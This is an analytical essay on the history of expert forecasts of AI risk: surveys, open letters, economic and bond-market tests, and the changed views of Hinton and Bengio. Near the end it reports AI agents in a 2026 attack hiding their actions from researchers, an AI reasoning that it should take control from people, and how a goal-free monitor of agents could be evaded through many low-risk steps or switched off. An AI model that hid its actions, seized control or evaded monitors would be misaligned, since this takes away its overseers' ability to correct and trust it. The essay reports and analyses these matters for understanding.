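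### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Both sides claimed to speak for the experts, but hardly anyone had surveyed them since Michie's poll of 1972. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they had run in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. Respondents also assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

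| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
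| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Respondents gave a median probability of 75% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that first level, and 10% that they would do so within two years. Among the most cited authors, the medians were 50% and 5%.

Müller and Bostrom summarised the answers as a 31% chance that the outcome would be "bad" or "extremely bad". That figure depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended a conference on building general intelligence gave 42% of the answers, and they expected it soonest and feared it most. Without them, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome falls from 18% to about 12%.

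People who dismissed the subject may also have ignored the invitation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To check whether other sceptics were missing from the responses, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email. The three who replied all expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the average for their group, but three replies are far too few to settle the question.

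Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's early dates came from their choice of sample, and asked a broader set of researchers the same question with the same definition. For a 50% chance, 200 authors from mainstream AI conferences gave a median of 2061, and 101 robotics experts gave 2065. Readers of a news website who took the same survey gave 2039, very close to the date from Müller and Bostrom's experts. The sample probably explains much of the difference between the two expert surveys but not all of it, since even the most cited authors in the earlier survey had answered 2050.

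### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) avoided some of these problems in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by inviting everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be the first to reply. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 (21%) answered. Respondents and non-respondents came from similar regions, but non-respondents had somewhat longer careers and more citations.

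The definition was also stricter, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. A smaller group was asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their forecast was 122 years. The two answers should be close, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the same kind of gap in later surveys in the series, which they could not explain.

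A rewording that moves the answer by 77 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and made one up on the spot. Forecasts also varied by where respondents had studied, with those who had undergraduate degrees from Asia expecting high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those with degrees from North America expecting it in 74. Some of the more specific forecasts were badly wrong. Respondents thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for students, but it took far less.

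Respondents' median probability that high-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely good" outcome was 20%, compared with 25% for a good outcome, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" one. The 8% from the most cited authors in the earlier survey is an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, so the difference between it and this median of 5% doesn't show that researchers had become less worried.

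Grace and colleagues also showed respondents part of an argument by Russell, which is roughly that if an objective leaves out something people care about, a machine that pursues the objective hard enough may push that thing to an extreme. For example, a self-driving car told only to minimise travel time would take corners fast enough to injure its passengers. Of those who answered, 70% said the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and 11% said the problem wasn't real. Yet 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Half rated the argument for an intelligence explosion as unlikely to be broadly correct.

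### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

Etzioni also doubted Müller and Bostrom's sample, and in March 2016 he ran his own poll. Through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), he wrote to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. Eighty (41%) replied, and Walsh reports that they included Geoffrey Hinton, Brooks and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked a single question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

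| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years away | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

That September, Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

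Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Etzioni had not asked anybody in his poll about a threat. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and had chosen "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reading, this answer made Russell, one of the best-known advocates of work on AI risk, an expert who saw no threat. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early. He had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell asked whether people should also ignore climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

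They also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. The most cited authors in the earlier survey gave a median date of 2050 for machines that merely match people in most jobs. Anyone who believed that in 2016 would put superintelligence more than 25 years away.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether people could control it. Two fellows who both expected it in 2060 would have given the same answer even if one thought it harmless and the other thought it would probably kill everyone. Etzioni's headline doesn't fit the results of the survey by Grace and colleagues, which ran a few months after his poll and did ask about harm. At least half of those who answered put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 5% or more.

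Dafoe and Russell overreached in places. They joked that Etzioni could have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but "more than 25 years" covers people who expect it in 30 years and people who expect it in a thousand. They also wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That group had 29 people, and the figure combines a disappointing future with the end of humanity. The quarter of fellows who answered "never" had a good reason to dismiss the danger, if they were right. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford, also described a race of superhuman robots as probably not even possible. Russell later wrote, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that it was surprising to hear AI researchers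 deny that their own field could succeed.

Etzioni's conclusion could still be defended by adding the premise that nothing useful can be done about a danger more than 25 years away, which was Ng's point about Mars. The two writers for the World Economic Forum disagreed. They expected high-level machine intelligence later than most AI scientists did, but wanted research to begin anyway because they thought making such a machine safe would take several decades. For example, if the research takes 30 years and the machine is 40 years away, the research has to start within ten years.

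None of these surveys asked how long the research would take. The 63% who told Grace and colleagues that other problems were more worthwhile at present probably agreed more with Etzioni's practical conclusion than with Russell's. Etzioni would have had a stronger case if he had argued that most experts saw a possible danger but thought it was too early to work on it.

Etzioni published a short response beneath the reply. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not withdraw his interpretation of the poll. A few years later, he proposed warning signs for judging when to start worrying.

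### The open letter of January 2015

More than a year before this dispute, Etzioni, Russell and Bostrom had all signed the same open letter. It came out of a meeting in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a new group that Tegmark had co-founded. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded reporters and didn't allow anyone to repeat a talk without the speaker's permission. They wanted AI researchers to speak frankly, and they also wanted a list of research that might help.

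McMillan (2015), in *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds*, reports that Musk took the stage at the meeting to discuss an intelligence explosion. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. Its signers agreed that AI could bring huge benefits, that it was worth studying how to avoid "potential pitfalls", and that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They cited the AAAI panel of 2008–09 as a forerunner, although that panel had been sceptical of the radical scenarios. An attached document listed research topics in computer science, law and economics.

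The open letter's aim was that machines should do what people want, which hardly anyone who builds them could object to. LeCun, Etzioni, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, and so did Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk. Other signers included all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson. LeCun could sign because he wanted reliable software, and Yudkowsky because he thought unreliable superintelligence would kill everyone. The first 70 or so signatures came from AI scientists and safety researchers, and the total eventually passed 11,000.

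Newspapers reported the open letter as a doomsday warning. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) blamed journalists who had not read it properly, and Tegmark complained on the website Edge that scaremongering was drowning out a sober call for research. In May 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander observed in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that "sceptics" and "believers" both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem without any panic, though with different emphasis. This was a fairly accurate description of what the two sides wanted done at the time, but they still disagreed about what would happen if nobody did the work.

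Musk read the signatures as support for his own concern. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said, and promised $10 million for research. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes several of the projects. One team would try to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others would study how machines could learn people's preferences by watching them, how machines could explain their decisions, or how to keep weapons under human control. A Stanford researcher received money to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial. Many of these projects would have been worth funding even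 if superintelligence never arrived, so sceptics could apply for the money as well as sign the letter.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute sought something more specific. It gathered researchers, executives and academics at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. LeCun, Etzioni, Bostrom, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind attended.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the Asilomar principles were written. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into a draft list, which they sent to the attendees for changes before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the principles and sometimes produced several competing versions of one. All the participants then voted on every version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90% supported. Just over a tenth of the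 participants could therefore block any principle, so one that assumed superintelligence was near, or that it wasn't, was unlikely to be adopted.

The last five of the 23 principles that passed concern the long term, and they include the words missing from the 2015 letter. Under Principle 21 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "catastrophic or existential risks" must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". As in Posner's calculation, the expected impact depends on the probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at zero can both sign the principle, though the first is calling for an enormous effort and the second for none. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that improve or copy themselves, and someone who thinks nobody will ever build such a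 system can agree to it without committing to anything.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but had reservations about Principle 19, which advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. He agreed with it as a scientist, but he thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon and would distract people from nearer problems. He was much more worried about job losses, or about a terrorist using AI to kill people, than about an AI system deciding to kill people on its own. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also endorsed the principle, but because he thought safety researchers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do, and prepare for AI that is as capable as possible.

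The principles were not binding. Principle 5 asks teams to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, but the signers set up no organization to check whether they did. Some lawmakers still took an interest. *CA ACR96*, a resolution introduced in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, repeats the principles and gives the number of AI and robotics researchers who signed them as 1,797.

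## From 2015: testing growth data and interest rates for signs of a singularity

In surveys, a small change of wording moved researchers' forecasts by decades. From 2015, a few economists instead worked out which economic figures ought to change if transformative machines were close, then checked whether those figures had changed.

William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on the economics of climate change, began by testing growth data for signs of an economic singularity, in which growth keeps accelerating because machines can replace human labour in production and research. He circulated his tests as a working paper in 2015 and published them in 2021 as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year, which would double an economy in under four years.

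### How far machines can replace workers

In Hanson's 1998 model, machines eventually became cheap enough to do nearly every job. Nordhaus treated replacement as a matter of degree, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms then use 2% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. If firms use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, usually because the machines still need people to operate them. For example, a bakery with only one baker doesn't gain much from a second oven.

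A standard production function with this feature is:

output = [0.3 × machines^ρ + 0.7 × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, "machines" means the number of machines multiplied by their quality, and the weights 0.3 and 0.7 are only illustrative. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes machines^0.3 × labour^0.7. Suppose the workforce stays the same while "machines" grows a thousandfold, and then a thousandfold again.

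| Elasticity | Output after the first thousandfold rise | Output after the second | Capital's share of income at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.1 times the start | 3.9 times | 1% |
| 1 | 7.9 times | 63 times | 30% |
| 1.25 | 24 times | about 4,800 times | 87% |

With an elasticity of 0.8, people limit output to about 4.2 times its starting level, however good the machines get. With an elasticity of 1, each thousandfold improvement in the machines multiplies output by 7.9. With an elasticity of 1.25, the first such improvement multiplies output by 24, and the second multiplies it again by about 200.

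If labour is constant, output grows at the growth rate of machines multiplied by capital's share of income. When the elasticity is above 1, that share rises towards 100%, so the same progress in machines produces faster and faster output growth.

Reinvestment then speeds up growth further. Suppose machines do nearly all the work, and reinvested output adds 10% to the stock of machines this year. If machines also get 10% more productive every year, there is more output to reinvest, so the stock grows by 11% next year, 12% the year after, and about 20% a year after seven years.

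Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, constant labour and machines that improve by 10% a year. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson noted that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Wages accelerate too. In the table's last row, after the first thousandfold rise, workers' share of income has fallen from 70% to 37%, but their pay is about 13 times higher because output is 24 times larger. In Hanson's own model, wages eventually fell because a machine could take over a worker's job completely.

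### Nordhaus's six tests

If the US economy were on this path, six trends should be visible in its statistics.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found | Implied distance |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It had slowed | None, since the trend pointed the wrong way |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year | About a century |
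| Capital goods become very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices were falling slowly | None |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output | None |
| Computers, software and other information capital take over the capital stock | Their share was rising slowly | More than a century |
| Wage growth speeds up | It had slowed | None |

Productivity growth is the most direct test, because a singularity is by definition an acceleration. Nordhaus also tested the make-up of the capital stock, because fast progress in computers can speed up the whole economy only if computers are a large part of it. By Hanson's count, four of the six predictions failed, with the best estimates in the opposite direction. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary, reports this as not before 2100.

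This is good evidence that computers had not started runaway growth by the 2010s. It is much weaker evidence about what AI might do later, because it relies on machines continuing to replace workers about as easily as they did in the past. Software in 2015 could run a payroll but couldn't do the rest of an accountant's job. A system that could do the whole job would raise the elasticity, and we couldn't predict that by extrapolating from earlier decades.

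The early stages of a singularity might also look ordinary. With the weights used above and a capital stock growing 3% a year, capital's share in Nordhaus's simulated economy would at first rise by about half a percentage point a year, much as it did in the US. The growth rate would rise by less than a tenth of a point a year, and booms and recessions could hide that change for a decade.

The tests are therefore better suited to detecting the kind of change Hanson expected in the 2008 debate than the kind Yudkowsky expected. Statisticians would notice Hanson's economy-wide acceleration, but if one project pulled ahead in weeks, the quarterly figures would come out too late to be useful. Nordhaus also tested only for the arrival of very productive machines, so his results would be the same whether or not people could control those machines.

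### The same tests on recent figures

Recent US figures can illustrate how the tests work, though they don't replace a proper update of Nordhaus's analysis. Output per hour outside farming was 2.2% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quartz (2026) gives the average as 2.1% a year, both since 1947 and since the end of 2019, so this test still shows no acceleration.

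The income figures look more like the approach to a singularity. Workers' combined income has fallen below half of GDP for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). But in Nordhaus's model wages should also be accelerating, whereas Quartz reports that hourly pay fell 1.4% after inflation in the first quarter.

One quarter proves very little, because forecasts of labour's share depend heavily on the period used. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, uses a different Bureau measure of labour's share, which fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, about 0.4 percentage points a year, labour's share would reach zero in about 125 years. But it fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026 alone, and if that happened every quarter, it would reach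 zero in under 15 years.

Productivity growth is similarly volatile. Its annual rate was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* release of January 2026, but only 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Measured over a full year, growth was 1.9% and 2.2%. Labour's share had also been falling for more than two decades, and economists have attributed the decline to foreign competition and the market power of large firms, neither of which has much to do with AI.

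### What interest rates should do

Growth statistics describe the past, while lenders have to think about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that long-term interest rates should already be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy or kill everyone. Their test uses a standard rule for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

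real rate = time preference + yearly extinction hazard + (curvature × growth)

Time preference is how strongly people prefer to have something now instead of a year from now. The hazard is the chance that everyone dies in a given year. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If curvature is 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

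| Case | Time preference | Hazard | Curvature × growth | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 1 × 2% | 3% |
| Deadly AI | 1% | 5% | 1 × 2% | 8% |
| Safe AI | 1% | 0% | 1 × 20% | 21% |

In the deadly case, a saver has a 5% chance each year of dying before they can spend the money, so they will lend only if the interest rate is about 5 percentage points higher. In the safe case, the saver expects to be 20% richer next year. An extra dollar will be worth about a sixth less to them then, so they want roughly 20% more dollars in return for waiting. Either way, people would rather spend now, so fewer lend, more want to borrow, and the interest rate rises.

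For this reason a high rate cannot show which of the two futures investors expect, but a low rate is evidence that they don't expect either one soon. Share prices are harder to interpret, because the prospect of safe AI might raise them and the prospect of deadly AI should lower them. (Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, later used growth and extinction risk to ask how much danger is worth accepting.)

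In an online post of January 2023 that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared the rule with actual rates. The 30-year real rate on US government debt had averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In late 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. In a version of the model that allows for uncertainty, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 raised the 30-year rate 6.5 percentage points above its level without AI, and a 50% chance by 2027 raised it 13 points. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

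The rule has some support in data. Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates tend to be higher when expected growth is higher. There is almost no direct evidence on extinction, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually kills in middle age, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people plan less for a future they don't expect to live to see, but not whether bond traders have thought about AI and extinction.

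In the model, raising the chance that the AI is deadly from 0% to 100% lifts the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, whereas an earlier arrival date can add many percentage points. Looking at interest rates is therefore almost entirely a test of the first of the three factors, the chance that superintelligence arrives by some date. An investor who thinks superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, but won't exist before 2080, has no reason to demand a higher rate on a 30-year bond.

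### How bonds reacted to new AI models

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi asked whether rates *move* when there is news about AI. In the first version of their study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), they found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price.) That version covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan.

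In July 2026, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) extended the sample to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often a fall of this size happens by chance. They repeated the analysis 5,000 times with trading days picked at random from the same years. For ten-year bonds, and a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, fewer than 1% of the random sets produced a result this extreme. After a correction for having tested many kinds of bond, that figure rises to about 4%, or 13% if the window is twice as long. The evidence is reasonably strong but not overwhelming.

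Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to find out what kind of news mattered. The typical Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that forecasters took as a sign of faster progress. The direction of this pattern stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi left out any two or three releases, although for some combinations the pattern was no longer statistically significant.

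Rates therefore moved the opposite way from what Chow and colleagues would expect from good news about AI. If their rule is right, investors responded by expecting less growth, a lower chance of extinction, or more uncertainty (which makes people save in case things go badly). Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty caused the change. The average release would then have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points.

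Those changes are too large to believe. The second adds up to 2.9 percentage points over 30 releases, so investors would have had to start by expecting at least a 2.9% yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance, and then lower their estimate with each new model. Extinction alone also cannot explain the result. It would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not alter their relative price, but that price did change for longer bonds.

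The rule may be too simple, because it treats everyone as one average investor. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an economy in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, because the gains go mostly to people who own shares, while those who rely on wages become more anxious to hold safe bonds. A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) modelled people competing to build up wealth before AI arrives, which pushed one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. If two reasonable sets of assumptions can give opposite results, the direction in which rates move is a poor guide to what investors believe.

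Another explanation, from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that growth from AI would bring in tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield even while they expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against a US government default and found no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against this idea.

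Daniel Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept under their own control but rose around the release of models that anyone could download. This fits Maresca's 2026 explanation fairly well if investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

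### Objections to the interest-rate test

A trader who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise. If long-term rates rose by three points, a fund that holds 20-year inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. Paul Christiano has said that he made a bet of this kind against 30-year government bonds. But the bet pays only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend the money. Traders who expect AI to kill everyone before markets react therefore have little reason to bet, and without their bets the rate stays low.

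Chow and colleagues accept this, and call the bet "get rich or die trying". They answer that someone who expects extinction should also borrow now and spend the money, which is worthwhile even if markets never react. Most people would struggle to borrow much this way, because banks won't lend large sums for 30 years without security. Someone who is only 30% sure of disaster also has to consider the 70% chance of having to repay the loan.

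Fear of extinction and fear of a catastrophe that leaves survivors could move interest rates in opposite directions. The rule adds the hazard to the interest rate because savings are worthless after extinction. After a terrible pandemic or a collapse, though, survivors' savings could be worth more than ever, so people who feared such a disaster might save more and push rates down.

Even safe AI might not raise rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth AI brings. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would soon mean little to them. But if it produced new things worth paying for, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, a rich person in 2050 might value an extra dollar as much as a poorer person does today. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this exception but note that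 the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

Other forces also move interest rates, often by more than AI is likely to. The US 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central bank policy were much more likely causes than AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a continuing debate at the Federal Reserve, where one governor argued that tariffs were pushing the underlying rate down sharply. In a University of Chicago poll reported in *Divergent*, a newsletter from the asset manager Robeco, nearly 60% of economists expected AI's effect on the underlying rate to be negligible.

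Finally, few investors may hold the alarming view, and the market rate roughly reflects the average view, weighted by wealth. If people with 2% of the world's wealth believed in a 5% yearly hazard and everyone else believed in none, the rate would rise by only about 0.1 points, far too little to notice in a year like 2022. The low rates that year show that investors with most of the wealth were not betting on transformative AI, but they don't show that the minority was wrong.

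The effect would be small even if everyone were moderately worried. The median researcher in the 2023 survey that Kauk reanalysed put the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Spread evenly over 30 years, that is about 0.17% a year. If every investor agreed with that researcher, the risk would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the interest rate. The test can provide evidence against a large and imminent danger, but it can't distinguish between investors all seeing no risk of extinction and all putting it at 5%.

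## 2022 to 2026: computer scientists who changed their minds and those who did not

Bond prices reflect investors' average view but not the reasons for it, whereas individual computer scientists explain their views. Several of the best known publicly changed theirs after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Both are large language models, which are neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections) trained mainly to predict the next word of a text. Other experts used the same systems and weren't alarmed.

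### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972, when nearly everyone around him thought they were a waste of time. In the 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Hinton said he didn't expect human-level machines before 2070. When the reporter asked whether people could control such a machine, he compared this to a child controlling its parents. A baby can control its mother because biology has wired her that way, he said, but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

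Hinton was therefore already pessimistic about controlling AI eight years before he became famous for that view. In 2023 he mostly changed his estimate of when AI would outsmart people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he had once thought it might take up to 50 years, and now tentatively said 5 to 20.

For most of his career, Geoffrey Hinton assumed that the brain was better than any neural network, and that networks would improve as they became more like it. Metz reports in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that this view began to change in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built much larger systems. TIME (2023) describes a "slow eureka moment" in February 2023, when he realised that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, just not yet as big.

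Hinton argues that computers can share knowledge more directly than brains can. A brain keeps its knowledge in the connections between its own neurons, which can't be copied into another brain, so a teacher has to put the knowledge into words and the student has to work it out again. Two computers, however, can run exactly the same network. A thousand copies can each read a different thousandth of a library and then pool the changes to their connections, after which every copy has learned from the whole library. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," Hinton said, as quoted in Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Computers need much more energy than a brain, but Hinton thought the advantage was worth it. He told Analytics India Magazine that GPT-4 had thousands of times more knowledge than a person in about 2% as many connections.

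This is a strong reason to think that machines can come to know more than any person, but a weaker reason to think they will reason better. It has no bearing on whether people can control them. On control, Hinton relies on Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example from September 2026, in which somebody asks an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI gets rid of the people, while a really smart one understands that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. The smarter AI might still take control from them because that is the quickest way to get things done.

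Hinton cited as evidence an attack in July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that take actions on computers) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He noted that people had told the agents to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents worked out for themselves how to cooperate and hide their actions from researchers. This behavior is good evidence that AI systems can adopt harmful subgoals nobody gave them, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would want to remove people altogether.

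Hinton's published probabilities refer to different things. In June 2024 he gave a 50-50 chance that AI would outsmart humanity, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), but that figure covers only the arrival of superintelligence. Fortune reports his 10% to 20% estimate for extinction as the risk *after* superintelligence exists, while Constantin's *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026) reports it as the risk over the coming decades. If superintelligence has only an even chance of arriving in that time, the first version implies an overall risk of 5% to 10%, half the second. Hinton has said that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

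Jensen Huang of Nvidia complained in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton was certainly wrong in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within about five years. A decade later, hospitals still employ them. But in June 2026 he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within ten years, according to Fortune (2026), and by that autumn the forecast looked cautious. Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His reply is fair if 10% is roughly right, but Huang disputed that figure.

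By November 2026 Hinton thought recursive self-improvement was close. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating people, but that people could still do a lot to prevent it. One of his ideas, from 2025, is to give AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, the exception he had allowed in 2015.

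### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun. In an essay on his website in August 2023, he wrote that he had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years without taking them seriously. He explained that it is painful to think your life's work might help to destroy people, so you look for reassuring arguments and find them. ChatGPT made it harder for him to stay reassured. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or longer to between 5 and 20 years.

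Bengio's realisation about speed led him to reconsider control, so the first two factors both rose. His explanation for not doing so earlier also makes the surveys of the 2010s slightly weaker evidence. If a researcher that eminent was avoiding the question, some of his colleagues may have given low probabilities for the same reason.

Bengio then tried to solve the problem by launching LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its main idea is an AI that has no goals and only makes predictions. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes how such a system could monitor the AI agents a company already uses and block their dangerous actions. Suppose an agent at a bank is about to delete some records. If the monitor estimates a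 3% chance that this causes serious harm and the bank has set the limit at 1%, the monitor blocks the deletion. Because the monitor has no goals, it should not distort its estimate to bring about a particular outcome.

The idea has difficulties. The monitor has to recognise harm in plans made by systems that may be cleverer than it is. It also has to assess the combined risk of many steps. If an agent takes a thousand steps that each carry an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, every step passes the bank's limit, but the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A company may also switch off a monitor that loses it business by blocking too much.

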